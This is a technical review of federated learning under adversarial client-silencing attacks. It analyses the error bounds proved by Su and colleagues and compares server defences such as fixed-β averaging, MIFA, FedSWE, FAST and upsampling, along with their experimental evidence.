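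Under a silence attack, σ also contributes to the bias, because the adversary sees the batches before choosing which clients to silence. In the earlier example of ten identical clients, half of whose batches pointed to 1 and half to 3, the adversary could shift one round's average from 2 to 1.75. If the batches split this way in every round, the model settles at 1.75, however small the steps. The floor therefore includes σ even if G is zero, and larger batches lower it.

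Absence alone doesn't create a permanent floor on the error. *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) studies clients that come and go at random, with unknown probabilities that differ between clients and change over time. FedAvg is biased in this setting, as it was when two of the ten clients responded only half the time.

Their algorithm, FedSWE, corrects this bias without knowing the probabilities, and they prove that it converges to a stationary point with no leftover error. Returning clients partly make up for missed work, and the server smooths its updates over several rounds. The proof requires that clients respond independently of each other and across rounds, and that each client's average chance of responding stays above some minimum within every window of P rounds. An adversary can break both requirements. If it silences the same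 client in every round, that client's chance of responding is zero, and the server receives no updates from which to recover the client's influence on the model.

### How small the budget has to be

The theorem for general objectives requires √ε·B ≤ 0.1. Since B is at least 1, ε can be at most 1%. If clients hold equal amounts of data, the theorem therefore covers an adversary that silences one client per round only if the server samples at least 100 clients, or 400 if B is 2.

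For strongly convex objectives, the condition is √ε·B < 0.1μ/L, where L/μ is the ratio of the problem's largest curvature to its smallest. Even a modest ratio of 10 requires ε to be below 0.01%, so the server could lose one client only if it sampled more than 10,000. Few federations are that large, and all cross-silo federations are far smaller.

Su and colleagues' experiments are far outside this range. In their main image experiment, the server samples ten clients with equal data, so silencing even one requires ε = 0.1, and they report results for ε = 0.8. The experiments test whether the fixed-β rule works in practice, but the theorem with its stated constants doesn't predict their results.

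Su and colleagues reply that 0.1 is only a convenient choice and that any constant below 1 will do, at the price of a larger bound. The threshold derived above shows how quickly the price rises. With B = 1, its square takes these values:

| Silence budget ε | Squared threshold, as a multiple of (G + σ)² |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.012 |
| 5% | 0.083 |
| 20% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 5.8 |
| 80% | 72 |

At a stationary point, the clients' own batch gradients have a mean squared length of at most G² + σ², so a limit of 72(G + σ)² on the global gradient guarantees almost nothing. The reply makes the theorem useful for budgets of perhaps 5% or 10%, but not for the harshest experiments. At ε = 80%, the theorem gives no bound once B exceeds 1.12.

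The limit on √ε·B is necessary. Suppose that 100 clients take part in every round, that one of them has the objective 50θ², and that the other 99 have constant objectives. Up to a constant, the global objective is ½θ², with its optimum at 0. The mean squared gradient is 100θ², so B is 10 and G is 0. If the adversary always blocks the client with the objective 50θ², √ε·B is 1 and the model never moves from its starting point. The floor formula would still give an error of zero, because G and σ are both zero.

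In other cases, the condition is much too strict. If all clients have identical data and noiseless gradients, an adversary with ε = 50% only halves the step, and training still reaches a stationary point. The theorem excludes this case because the lemma uses the full length of each silenced gradient, including the part that all clients share, even though removing that part slows training without changing its direction.

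The same limit on the squared distance also holds without the requirement of more than 10,000 clients. A strongly convex function satisfies ‖∇F(θ)‖ ≥ μd, where d is the distance from θ to the minimizer, so dividing the general theorem's floor by μ² gives 4ε(G + σ)²/μ². This requires only √ε·B ≤ 0.1, whatever L/μ is. The stricter condition behind the 10,000-client requirement gives the faster rate and a guarantee for the last model, but it does not lower the floor.

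### What an assessor would have to know

Calculating the floor for a real system requires B, G and σ. The (B, G) condition covers every possible model, which nobody can check, but the proof uses it only at the models that training visits. The quantity to measure at each of these models is the sum of wᵢ‖gᵢ‖² over all clients. Each client could calculate its own term, a single number, and secure aggregation could add the terms without revealing any of them. But silenced clients wouldn't report their terms, so the server would have to measure the sum before an attack begins or over a channel that the adversary can't block.

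The limit on the step size can be a further obstacle. The 2023 version of the preprint sets it at 1/(10βsLB²), which is at most 1/(2,500L) with the main image experiment's settings of β = 10 and 25 local steps. Many neural networks also use activation functions with a kink, where the gradient jumps, so they aren't strictly L-smooth for any L.

For objectives that are convex but not strongly convex, Su and colleagues leave the question open. Linear regression with more parameters than examples is of this kind, because the loss is completely flat in some directions. Setting μ to zero makes the limit on the distance infinite. The general theorem still guarantees a small gradient, but on a long, gentle slope the gradient can be small while the loss is far above its minimum. Convexity does give

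F(θ) − F(θ*) ≤ ‖∇F(θ)‖ · ‖θ − θ*‖

so a limit on how far the model can wander would turn the result into a limit on the loss. The theorem provides no such limit.

### What changed between versions

The 2023 version of the preprint requires √ε·B < 0.8 and leaves the constant in the floor unspecified. The 2024 version requires √ε·B < 0.1 and gives the constant as 4. The floor is of order ε(G + σ)² in both versions.

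The claim of convergence "to a stationary point" in the journal abstract of *Federated Learning Under Adversarial Silence Attacks* can't be literally true for every adversary the preprint allows. In the 400-client example, the objective is strongly convex and the adversary's budget is only 0.25%, yet the model converges to 0, where the global gradient is −0.05. Anyone citing the abstract as a guarantee should add the error floor and take the constants from the theorems in the version they cite.

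## The error that no training algorithm can remove

The error floor of 4ε(G + σ)² could simply mean that FedAvg and FedProx are poor algorithms for this situation. Su and colleagues prove that a better algorithm would not remove it. For every training algorithm and every number of rounds, there are clients and an adversary with silence budget ε that leave an expected squared gradient of at least

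ε(G² + σ²) / (8(1 − ε))

If the objective is μ-strongly convex, the expected squared distance to the optimum is at least this quantity divided by μ².

Theorists call such a result a *minimax* lower bound. An algorithm's maximum error is its error with the clients and adversary that are worst for it, and the bound applies even to the algorithm that makes this maximum as small as possible. The bound doesn't measure how much harm an attack does in a particular federation, where the clients may be much more alike than in the worst case.

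In the theorem, the algorithm may use random numbers and unlimited computation. It doesn't have to be federated, because it receives the complete loss function of every responding client in each round, whereas FedAvg receives only an update from each. Neither longer training nor more information from the responding clients can lower the bound.

### Two federations that look the same

In the 400-client example, 399 clients had a best value of 0 and one had 20, so the optimum was 0.05. The adversary silenced the unusual client in every round. In a second, uniform federation, the silenced client's best value is also 0, so the optimum is 0. The server receives the same 399 replies in both federations, so it must return the same answer. The best compromise is 0.025, which has a squared error of 0.000625 in each federation. Any other answer is further from one of the two optima. The formula guarantees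 an error of at least about 0.0003, roughly half as much.

The general proof follows the same steps. Suppose every client whose updates reach the server has the gradient μθ. The silenced clients, a fraction ε of the total, also have this gradient in the uniform federation, but in the mixed federation they have the gradient μθ + u, where u is a fixed vector.

1. The global gradient is μθ in the uniform federation and μθ + εu in the mixed one.
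2. These differ by εu at every model, so whatever the server outputs, the global gradient has a length of at least ε‖u‖/2 in one of the two federations.
3. In the mixed federation, the clients' gradients have a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖u‖². The (B, G) condition with B = 1 allows a variance of G², so u can be as long as G/√(ε(1 − ε)).
4. Squaring ε‖u‖/2 then gives εG²/(4(1 − ε)).

For the 400 clients, this bound is 0.000625, exactly the error of the best compromise. Su and colleagues prove the same bound with σ in place of G. The combined formula has an 8 instead of a 4 because the larger of the two bounds is at least their average.

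### Silencing a different client every round

The bound for σ holds even when there is no lasting difference between clients. Suppose all 400 clients draw on the same data, and their best value is 0.05. In each round, one client, picked at random, draws a batch that points to 20, while the other batches point to 0. An adversary that sees the batches makes that client unavailable. The server then receives only 0s, so it can't distinguish this case from one in which every batch always points to 0. G is zero and σ² is 0.9975. The best compromise between 0 and 0.05 has the same squared error as before, 0.000625.

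Each client goes missing only about once in 400 rounds, so the absence counts would look normal. Averaging each client's replies over many rounds doesn't help either, because the adversary has removed the unusual batches from every client's record.

The proof has a limitation that matters for small federations. It assumes that exactly a fraction ε of the clients draw an unusual batch in each round, so the draws are not independent. If each of the 400 clients independently had a 1/400 chance, two or more would draw an unusual batch in about 26% of rounds, and the adversary could silence only one of them. A server programmed with the two possible cases could identify the right one as soon as it received a 20.

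In a large federation, the number of unusual batches varies less relative to the budget, so making them slightly rarer than the budget allows repairs the proof for a run of fixed length. If the adversary can silence only one or two clients per round and the draws are independent, the theorem doesn't determine how large the noise term must be.

### Fixed and changing sets of bad clients

Much of the theory of Byzantine clients assumes that the bad clients stay the same throughout training. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, use a very similar pair of cases to prove that differences between clients cause an unavoidable error. But their bound has no noise term, and their algorithm's error falls to zero over time if all clients have the same data.

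The algorithm relies on the fixed identities. Each client sends its momentum, a running average whose noise shrinks as it covers more rounds. The honest clients' momenta then become nearly equal, and a client that keeps pushing in another direction stands out. Even plain averaging would work if all clients had the same data and an adversary could only silence clients chosen before training, because the remaining clients would be representative.

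An adversary that chooses its targets after seeing the current round also breaks a step in the proof. Karimireddy and colleagues average the updates in small random groups, called *buckets*, before applying a robust aggregation rule. The proof requires a bucket without bad clients to have the same expected average as the honest clients overall. In a counterexample from Su and colleagues, the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 are split at random into two pairs, and the adversary corrupts the smaller value in the pair with the larger average. Over all possible splits, the untouched pair averages 2, and the three uncorrupted values average more than 2.5.

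If the adversary changes its targets in only some rounds, the number of changes matters. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) studies this for clients with identical data. Byzantine clients can introduce a bias of order σ√δ per round, where δ is their share of all clients. The selection bias from silence has the same square root. The paper's algorithm nearly matches the convergence rate for a fixed Byzantine set if the set changes in at most about √T of the T rounds, or about 100 of 10,000. Beyond that, the guarantee gets worse in proportion to the number of changes. Since a server can treat a missing message as an arbitrary false one, the result should also cover silence under the same assumptions.

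The algorithm tolerates changes because it uses little history, about log T rounds on average, whereas momentum typically uses about √T rounds. A longer history helps when the bad clients stay the same, but hurts when clients switch between honest and bad, because old false updates still count. Dorfman and colleagues also note that the earlier impossibility result for bad clients that change every round applies when their number is logarithmic in T. Presumably, as with the 400 independent clients, a smaller number couldn't cover up every unusual draw.

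The most direct recent comparison is *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2026), which studies Byzantine clients under random client sampling. The server stores the latest momentum from every client and aggregates the stored values with the new ones, so Byzantine clients don't gain a majority even in a round where they make up most of the sample. The remaining error is of order δG², with no noise term. Unlike the error in earlier methods, it doesn't grow when the server samples fewer clients.

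This guarantee requires that the set of bad clients is fixed, and that honest clients take part at random and always respond when sampled. An adversary that silences chosen honest clients violates the second condition. The proof also covers only a small fraction of bad clients, about one in 600 with typical constants and few clients per round, while the experiments use one in five.

Maric and Abbas describe another intermediate case, in which a fixed set of malicious clients chooses when to take part, for example only in rounds with few responders. They derive how often a defence's conditions fail, but not how large the resulting error is. If the conditions have an independent 1% chance of failing in each round, the chance that they fail at least once in 200 rounds is 87%.

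Byzantine theory usually defines the objective over honest clients only, which complicates the comparison. Silenced clients are honest, so their data still count towards F. If the objective left them out, silencing the same clients in every round would by definition cause no error, but the model might still fail for the people whose data are missing.

### How closely the upper and lower bounds match

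The abstract of *Federated Learning Under Adversarial Silence Attacks* states that the simple variants of FedAvg and FedProx can achieve the fundamental limits, which is true up to a constant factor. Since (G + σ)² is at most 2(G² + σ²), the error floor proved for these algorithms is at most 8ε(G² + σ²). For small ε, the lower bound is about ε(G² + σ²)/8. These bounds differ by a factor of about 64 in the squared gradient norm, or about 8 in the norm.

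Most of this gap comes from the proofs and can be closed with a little more algebra. For the lower bound, replace the uniform federation with one in which the silenced client's best value is −20. The two optima are then −0.05 and 0.05, and the best compromise is 0, with a squared error of 0.0025. FedAvg ended up at exactly this value, so in this pair of cases no algorithm beats it. The change makes the bound four times larger. Another factor of 2 comes from a construction that uses both kinds of difference at once, by letting some clients draw the unusual batch more often than others. The lower bound becomes

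ε(G² + σ²) / (1 − ε)

The upper bound improves if the proof doesn't split the selection bias into separate terms for B, G and σ. Write x again for the length of the global gradient. For very small steps, F falls on average as long as x² is greater than ε(B²x² + G² + σ²). Solving for x² gives the floor

ε(G² + σ²) / (1 − εB²)

With B = 1, this equals the improved lower bound. The factor of 64 is therefore a poor measure of what the adversary can do. At ε = 80%, both formulas give 4(G² + σ²), which is far below the earlier threshold of 72(G + σ)² but still too large for a useful guarantee. The improved lower bound shows that no algorithm or proof can reduce this value without further assumptions.

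The lower bound's proof leaves a gap because it assumes that the server samples every client in each round. Suppose instead that the server samples ten of 100 clients per round and the adversary can silence one of those ten. Any two clients will eventually appear in the same sample, so the adversary can permanently hide only one client, or 1% of the total instead of 10%. A server that stores what each client sent could therefore do better than the bound suggests. The advantage is smaller when samples are large. In the earlier example with 6,000 clients and 1,000 per round, a cap of 12.5% was almost always enough to hide 8.3% of all clients for 200 rounds.

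### Assumptions that change the limit

If the adversary can't see the current batches, batch noise averages out and only the G term remains. In the example of 400 clients with the same data, such an adversary would have a 1/400 chance of picking the client with the unusual batch. Su and colleagues stress that the noise part of their lower bound requires the adversary to choose clients based on the batches drawn. An observer of encrypted traffic can't do this, so batch noise should add little to its attack.

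The theorem assumes that a silenced client's batch is lost, but a real client still has the data and could send the blocked update along with its next one. In the noise example, ten different clients might have an unusual update waiting after ten rounds. The adversary can silence only one client per round, so most of these updates would soon get through. None of the works discussed here proves an error floor for this scheme.

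A client could also remove the batch noise by computing each gradient on all its data, which may be practical for a client with 500 images. Dorfman and colleagues instead consider an unlimited stream of fresh data. Batches would then have to grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, and each client would need on the order of T² gradient computations, or about four million for 2,000 rounds.

**The server has data of its own.** This data can distinguish the two federations, which otherwise look the same. A single genuine example from the silenced client would show whether its best value is 0 or 20. Random examples from the whole population also help, but the server needs many. In the 400-client example, an average of n random examples has an expected squared error of about 1/n. This is 0.0025 with 400 examples, no better than FedAvg under attack, and 0.00025 with 4,000.

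Karimireddy and colleagues mention methods that overcome differences between clients when the server has the entire training set, but point out that this assumption doesn't fit standard federated learning. A small sample is more useful if it comes from the groups that an adversary could cut off.

**Other clients hold the same information.** If every client's gradient is zero at the optimum, G is zero. This can happen in an *overparameterised* model, which has enough parameters to fit all the data. Karimireddy et al. and Otsuka et al. prove that the remaining error then disappears for fixed Byzantine clients. When clients are silenced instead, the error would also disappear if the batch noise vanished at the optimum.

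A large model isn't enough if only the silenced clients have examples of some class. In an earlier example, one of 100 clients supplied the whole gradient, and silencing it stopped training even though G was zero. The data must be redundant, so that no group of clients small enough to silence is the only source of something the model needs to learn.

Even then, the server has to use the redundancy. Suppose that two of the 400 clients have a best value of 20, so the optimum is 0.1, and the adversary silences one of them. Plain averaging of the replies then gives about 0.05. If the server could identify the two clients as duplicates, it could count the remaining one twice and recover the optimum.

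**No client is extremely unusual.** In the lower bound, the silenced clients' gradients differ more from everyone else's as the budget shrinks, by about ten times G at ε = 1%. If no batch gradient differs from the global gradient by more than V, silencing a fraction ε leaves a squared gradient of at most about ε²V². With ε = 1%, V = 3G and no noise, this is about 0.0009G², compared with 0.01G² in the general case. As with B and G, an assessor needs to measure V before an attack starts.

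## Choosing a server algorithm that withstands silenced clients

No server algorithm can remove the error floor in general, but a server can limit how far the model moves in a bad round, store what absent clients sent earlier, or select clients with similar data more often. When clients' data differ, only the fixed-β rule of Su and colleagues has a guarantee against an adversary that can silence different clients in every round. The other methods are supported by proofs for milder kinds of absence, or by experiments alone.

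### Moving less when fewer clients respond

The fixed-β rule, which moves the model less when fewer clients respond, adds almost no overhead. The server stores only the current model and doesn't track which clients respond. It needs only the weighted sum of the updates, which secure aggregation can provide if each client multiplies its update by its own weight before sending it.

The guarantee covers an adaptive adversary, but as stated it requires a silence budget of at most 1%.

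β is usually M/K, but a smaller value can work better. When Su and colleagues rotated the attack among groups of clients, the best algorithm was the fixed-β variant of FedAvg with β = √(M/K). With ten of 100 clients sampled, that is about 3.2 instead of 10, so the model moves only 32% as far as under FedAvg even if everyone responds. A small β smooths out the differences between one small sample of clients and the next, but it slows training. In the same tests, raising β from 1 to √(M/K) made training faster.

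### Reusing a silent client's last update

In MIFA, which Gu and colleagues proposed in 2021, the server stores the latest update from every client. In each round, it replaces the stored updates of the clients that respond and then averages all stored updates, old and new. A silent client therefore keeps its weight in the average, although its update becomes outdated.

In the ten-client example, suppose that the two unusual clients get an update through when the model is at θ₀, and that the adversary silences them from then on. If each update is a single gradient step, the average of the stored gradients is

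0.8θ + 0.2(θ₀ − 10)

This is zero at θ = 2.5 − 0.25θ₀. The optimum is 2, so the model's final distance from it is a quarter of what it was when the server last received updates from the two clients. If θ₀ is 1, the model ends at 2.25, whereas FedAvg would end at 0. But if the adversary silences the clients when the model is still at 18, MIFA ends at −2, which is further from the optimum than FedAvg's result.

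MIFA should therefore work better against an adversary that has to watch for 30 rounds than against one that knows its targets from the start. If the server has never received an update from a client, it has nothing to reuse. An adversary that can see the batches could also let through one misleading update and then silence the client, so that the server reuses that update in every later round.

MIFA's guarantee for non-convex objectives doesn't cover this adversary because, according to Xiang and colleagues, the proof requires a fixed limit on how long any client stays inactive. They point out that even ordinary random sampling violates this condition, since a client can go unselected for any number of rounds.

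Storing one update per client takes memory equal to the size of the model times the number of clients. For Google's next-word model, an update takes about 5.6 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. Storing one from each of ten organisations would take 56 megabytes, but storing one from each of the model's 1.5 million users would take about 8.4 terabytes. Most of this would be wasted, since a phone that takes part only once never replaces its stored update.

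Clients could hold the memory instead. Each client would store its last update and send the difference between that and its new one, and the server would add these differences to a running average. This needs little server memory and works with secure aggregation. However, a client needs confirmation that its message arrived. If an adversary blocks the upload and the client replaces its stored update anyway, that update no longer matches the client's contribution to the server's average.

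### Robust aggregation can discard the wrong clients

Defences against Byzantine clients reduce the influence of unusual updates. Su and colleagues tested centered clipping, which shortens long deviations before averaging, and the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. They ran each method with and without bucketing the updates in random pairs.

With one parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, which is 0 in the ten-client example even without an attack. Bucketing in pairs still gives a median of 0. The five averages are 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0 if the two unusual clients land in the same pair, and 5, 5, 0, 0 and 0 if they don't.

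When clients' data differ, the guarantees of these methods typically cover only a fixed set of bad clients. Even if a guarantee covered silenced clients, a rule that distrusts unusual clients would be a poor choice against an adversary trying to remove them.

### Comparing the algorithms under attack

Su and colleagues compared their fixed-β variants of FedAvg and FedProx with the original algorithms and MIFA. The adversary used its candidate list on the image data, and on the Shakespeare text it silenced the clients with the largest updates. Each client's synthetic data came from a different random classification rule, and some clients had far more data than others.

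| Data and model | Clients, sampled per round | ε | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | 100, 10 | 0.8 | Fixed-β variants did best and trained more smoothly than the originals; MIFA beat FedAvg |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | 100, 10 | 0.2 | Fixed-β FedProx slightly ahead; FedAvg, its variant and MIFA about equal |
| Shakespeare, small recurrent network | 125, 20 | 0.7 | Fixed-β FedAvg did best and trained most smoothly; FedProx not tested |
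| Synthetic, logistic regression | 100, 10 | 0.9 and 0.7 | Fixed-β variants similar to the originals; MIFA fluctuated strongly |

The results are shown only as curves, with no table of final accuracies and no measure of variation between repeated runs, so small differences between algorithms mean little. The models are also weak, with the accuracy axes of the CIFAR-10 plots ending at around 50%.

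All these budgets are far above the theorem's 1%. In the image experiment, the short candidate list also held the average number of silenced clients to 3.5 at ε = 0.8, compared with 1.9 at ε = 0.2. The adversary could reach its cap of eight in only about 0.3% of rounds.

These averages largely explain the curves. At ε = 0.8, about 6.5 clients respond in an average round, so the fixed-β rule moves the model 65% as far as FedAvg would with the same replies. At ε = 0.2, about 8.1 respond and the figure is 81%. This smaller gap would explain why the algorithms behave more alike in the milder test.

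A smaller step may therefore account for much of the advantage. FedAvg, MIFA and the fixed-β variant of FedAvg all used the same initial learning rate, and the preprint includes no run of FedAvg with its server step cut to 65%. Such a run might have been nearly as smooth, but it would still differ in the worst rounds. In about 8% of rounds at ε = 0.8, four or fewer clients respond. FedAvg then replaces the model with the average of those clients' models, even though most of their images come from a handful of classes. The fixed-β rule moves the model at most 40% of the way towards that average.

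The preprint instead claims that the test is harsher because only two clients respond per round, but that number doesn't fit the candidate list. If two is correct, the attack was much stronger than the one described. Su and colleagues released code in 2026 with *Federated Learning Under Adversarial Silence Attacks*, and running it and counting the clients that respond in each round would settle the question.

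MIFA's fluctuations on the synthetic data may come from the large differences in how much data each client holds. With a tenth of the clients sampled per round, the server waits ten rounds on average for a new update from a given client, even without an attack. Until then it reuses the old one, and if that client holds much of the data, the model can easily overshoot. On the same data, the fixed-β variants had no clear advantage over the originals. All four reached comparable accuracy after 4,000 rounds, though the variants' curves were slightly smoother.

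### An unequal test of the robust methods

In the same experiments, centered clipping and the geometric median lagged far behind the fixed-β variants on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.8. At ε = 0.2, every robust method except the geometric median without bucketing came close to the fixed-β variants. Doubling the training to 4,000 rounds improved both bucketing methods, but fixed-β FedProx still did best.

However, clients took only one local step per round under the robust methods, compared with 25 under the fixed-β variant of FedAvg and ten under the fixed-β variant of FedProx. On Shakespeare, it was one step against 200. Su and colleagues tuned the learning rates, but tuning can't fully make up for so much less local training. The robust methods' lag is therefore weak evidence that robust aggregation itself fails when clients are silent.

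Centered clipping may also have clipped almost nothing. Each client sent its momentum, which is a running average of its gradients, and the clipping length was 100. Momentum can exceed that length only if some gradients do. Gradients that long seem unlikely for such a small network, so this method was probably close to plain averaging.

Su and colleagues also had to adapt the robust methods to clients that don't respond, so the server reused each absent client's last momentum, much as MIFA reuses updates. The tests therefore compare the fixed-β rule with a combination of robust aggregation, memory and little local training, not with the robust methods in their original form.

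### Correcting for clients that respond less often

A server could correct for a client that responds half the time by doubling that client's weight. This would remove the bias from unequal availability, but response rates are usually unknown and can change. FedSWE, an algorithm by Xiang and colleagues, makes a similar correction without estimating the rates.

A client that responds after missing nine rounds multiplies its update by ten. Over time, each client's multipliers add up to the number of rounds that have passed, so a client that responds rarely contributes about as much as one that responds often. This takes no extra training, because the client only scales the update it has just computed.

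The server then calculates

θₜ₊₁ = (Σ θ̃ᵢ + kθₜ) / (R + k)

where R is the number of responding clients and θ̃ᵢ is client i's model after the multiplication. The effect is as if k additional clients always returned the current model unchanged. With k = 100, each reply has a weight of 1/110 if ten clients respond and 1/102 if only two do. Under FedAvg, with equal datasets, the weight would jump from 1/10 to 1/2. FedSWE therefore also limits how far the model moves when few clients respond, much as a fixed β does.

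The server sends the new model only to the clients that have just responded. The other clients keep an older version and train from it when they return. Xiang and colleagues prove that this can fail with k = 0. Suppose two clients have best values of 100 and −100 and respond in alternate rounds. Neither ever receives the other's contributions, and the server's model keeps jumping between the two values. With k = 1, the model reached the correct value, 0. In their experiments, setting k to about the number of clients worked best.

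The guarantee covers only clients that drop out independently and at random. Xiang and colleagues report that the method also helped in experiments with correlated availability, but none of the patterns they describe targets clients for the value of their data. An adversary could even exploit the multiplier by silencing a client for 49 rounds and then letting through an update from a misleading batch, which would count 50 times. The server could cap the multiplier, but that would leave some of the bias in place.

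FedSWE works with secure aggregation because the server needs only the sum of the clients' models and the number of responders. The server also stores only one model. FedSWE doesn't suit phones that take part only once, because under the published rules a client that first responds in round 1,000 would still train the initial model and then multiply the result by 1,000.

### Occasional rounds with a random sample

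*FAST* (Li, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025) allows any pattern of client absence in most rounds. In the remaining rounds, called *snapshots*, the server makes sure the participants are a uniformly random sample of all clients. It can do this by inviting extra clients, as Google's system does, and waiting longer for their replies.

The experiments simulated three patterns in which some clients took part much more often than others, each generated from a different probability distribution. The table gives the accuracy of a small image network on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and about ten taking part per round.

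| Participation pattern | No snapshots | 10% of rounds | 30% of rounds | 50% of rounds | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 68.3% | 73.0% | 76.8% | 78.0% | 80.2% |
| Gamma | 70.9% | 74.8% | 75.7% | 77.8% | 80.2% |
| Weibull | 71.7% | 74.1% | 75.8% | 79.2% | 80.2% |

Snapshots in half of the rounds recovered most of the lost accuracy. But on clothing images with more uneven data, accuracy remained three to seven points below the 84.1% that the model reached with a random sample in every round.

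The proof imposes no conditions on the other rounds, so in principle an adversary could control them completely. But an adversary that can block a client's connection can also block it during a snapshot, and waiting longer doesn't help. The method needs to reach clients through a connection the adversary can't block. A group of hospitals, for example, might deliver some updates over a separate line.

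Even perfect snapshots don't remove a persistent bias. In the ten-client example, if every other round is a snapshot and the adversary silences the two unusual clients in all the ordinary rounds, the replies average 0 in ordinary rounds and 2 in snapshots. With small steps, the model settles near 1, halfway between FedAvg's result and the optimum.

The theorem avoids this contradiction by requiring many snapshots. For strongly convex objectives, their share q must satisfy

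q ≥ 1 − (μsη − 16L²s²η²) / (4V²)

where s is the number of local steps, η is their size, and V bounds the gap between any client's gradient and the global gradient. The right side approaches 1 as η shrinks, and the remaining error disappears only if η shrinks. In the ten-client example, μ and L are 1 and V is 8, so with one local step the theorem requires snapshots in more than 99.99% of rounds, whatever the step size. Li and colleagues acknowledge that extremely uneven data might require a random sample in every round. The experiments with 10% or 30% snapshots are therefore more relevant to practice than the proof.

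An adaptive version raises q when accuracy falls from one round to the next and lowers it when accuracy rises. By default, a fall of four percentage points adds 0.04 to q. This version would probably respond too weakly to a targeted attack, because destroying accuracy on one class out of ten or more changes overall accuracy by only a few points.

### Sampling the remaining holders more often

Severi and colleagues designed *upsampling* to defend a target population. The server scores clients by the same loss differences that the adversary uses to find its targets. It then doubles the sampling probability of the highest-scoring clients and reduces that of the others.

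With n clients, a list of k, and a factor λ by which listed clients become more likely, the probabilities for each draw are

λ/n for listed clients, and (n − kλ) / (n(n − k)) for the others.

If the server lists 15 of 60 clients and λ is 2, it selects each listed client with probability 1/30 per draw and each unlisted client with probability 1/90. A round of ten clients then includes five listed ones on average, compared with 2.5 under uniform sampling.

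Upsampling gives more weight to clients whose data is similar to that of the silenced clients, so a server could recover the optimum when an adversary silenced one of two identical clients. The next table shows how well this worked, measured by final accuracy on the target class, when the adversary could read the updates.

| Dataset and class | Holders, number silenced | No attack | Attack | Attack with upsampling |
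|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, class 1 | 9, 6 | 92% | 25% | 76% |
| EMNIST, class 0 | 15, 10 | 80% | 50% | 71% |
| FashionMNIST, class 0 | 15, 5 | 47% | 36% | 62% |
| DBPedia, class 1 | 15, 5 | 87% | 17% | 96% |
| DBPedia, class 9 | 15, 5 | 60% | 17% | 91% |

On DBPedia, ten holders remain, and upsampling raises accuracy above its level before the attack because the average sample had too few holders of the class even then. Severi and colleagues note that upsampling can help such classes even when nobody is attacking, but they don't report results for that case. Their results therefore don't show how much the attack still lowers accuracy when the server already uses upsampling.

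On EMNIST, the adversary silences six of the nine clients that hold the class. This raises the share of rounds with no holder from 37% to 73%. If the server finds the remaining three and doubles their chances of being sampled, the share falls to about 51%. Accuracy is highest without the attack, lower with the attack and upsampling, and lowest with the attack alone. If the adversary silenced all nine holders, upsampling would not help because there would be no holders left to sample.

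The improvement didn't come at the expense of other classes. On DBPedia, upsampling raised overall accuracy under attack from 91% to 97%.

### The data and the secrecy that upsampling needs

The server can't calculate the scores without examples from the target population, so its operator has to decide in advance which populations need protection and obtain data from each. Without examples of a minority language, for instance, the server can't identify which clients improve the model for that language. The server can also list only some clients for favoured sampling, at most half with a factor of 2, and the more it lists, the less often it samples the rest.

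A silenced client may keep a high score from earlier rounds and take up a place on the invitation list, so the server should leave out clients that have stopped responding. If important clients never return, the server can also recruit replacements. Severi and colleagues suggest finding new clients with data from the affected population, which is much easier among millions of phones than among ten hospitals.

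Upsampling has no guarantee against an adaptive adversary, and it can reveal the server's list. In the example with 15 listed clients out of 60, each listed client takes part in about a third of rounds and each of the others in about a ninth. After 36 rounds, an observer who sees only which clients take part would count about 12 appearances for each listed client and four for each of the others. The adversary in the tests didn't use these counts, but a real one could, and would then have a better list of targets than its own scores provide. The server could make this harder by also raising the sampling probabilities of some unimportant clients.

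### When the server sees only the sum

With secure aggregation, the server has to give all participants in a round the same score, as an adversary watching encrypted traffic does, so it identifies the holders less reliably.

In the following comparison by Severi and colleagues, the adversary sees only encrypted traffic and the server uses upsampling. In the last two columns, some clients also send false updates, and the server clips long updates.

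| Dataset, class and holders | Silence, updates visible | Silence, secure aggregation | Silence and false updates, updates visible | Silence and false updates, secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, class 1, 9 | 96% | 93% | 88% | 73% |
| EMNIST, class 0, 9 | 76% | 67% | 68% | 55% |
| FashionMNIST, class 0, 15 | 71% | 70% | 69% | 65% |
| DBPedia, class 1, 15 | 97% | 96% | 95% | 93% |

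The losses are small where shared scores already identify most of the holders, as on DBPedia, and larger on EMNIST, especially early in training. For class 1 with nine holders, after 50 rounds, accuracy under silence alone was 88% if the server could see the updates and 72% if it couldn't.

The last column also assumes that clipping still works. A server that receives only a sum can't clip each client's update, and a malicious client may not clip its own. The parties running the secure computation would have to clip the updates before adding them, which a protocol that only adds can't do.

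### When some clients may lie

Upsampling fails when malicious clients send false updates and the server doesn't clip them to a maximum length. In the DBPedia attack with five silenced and five malicious clients, accuracy on class 1 was 0% with clipping alone, 3% with upsampling alone and 94% with both. On EMNIST, with nine clients holding class 1 data, six silenced clients and six malicious ones, accuracy with both defences was only 30%, compared with 92% without an attack.

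A server with its own trustworthy data can judge the updates directly. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) uses such data to group clients by loss. The method needs only one honest client besides the server and works even when the number of malicious clients is unknown. The paper proves a bound on the remaining error. On three image datasets, the method outperformed plain averaging, the median and Krum against flipped labels, reversed updates and random noise.

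The server needs only one honest client to resist false updates, but that client can't replace the data of clients that an adversary has silenced. The server's own data need to include the groups at risk of being silenced. Otherwise, an honest update from a rare group might look harmful, and the server could reject it.

### Matching the defence to the situation

A fixed β is a sensible default because it adds little overhead and combines easily with upsampling. The other choices depend on what data the server can access and store.

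| Situation | Reasonable choice | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Few clients hold the key data | Upsample the remaining holders and recruit more; with a few organisations, also store their last updates | The server lacks data from the group, or the adversary silences every holder from the start |
| Secure aggregation hides individual updates | Fixed β, with upsampling based on changes in the combined model | The server finds the holders slowly and lists many wrong clients |
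| The server has little memory | Fixed β; FedSWE if clients return regularly and absence is probably random | Fixed β doesn't replace missing data, and an adversary can exploit FedSWE's multiplier |
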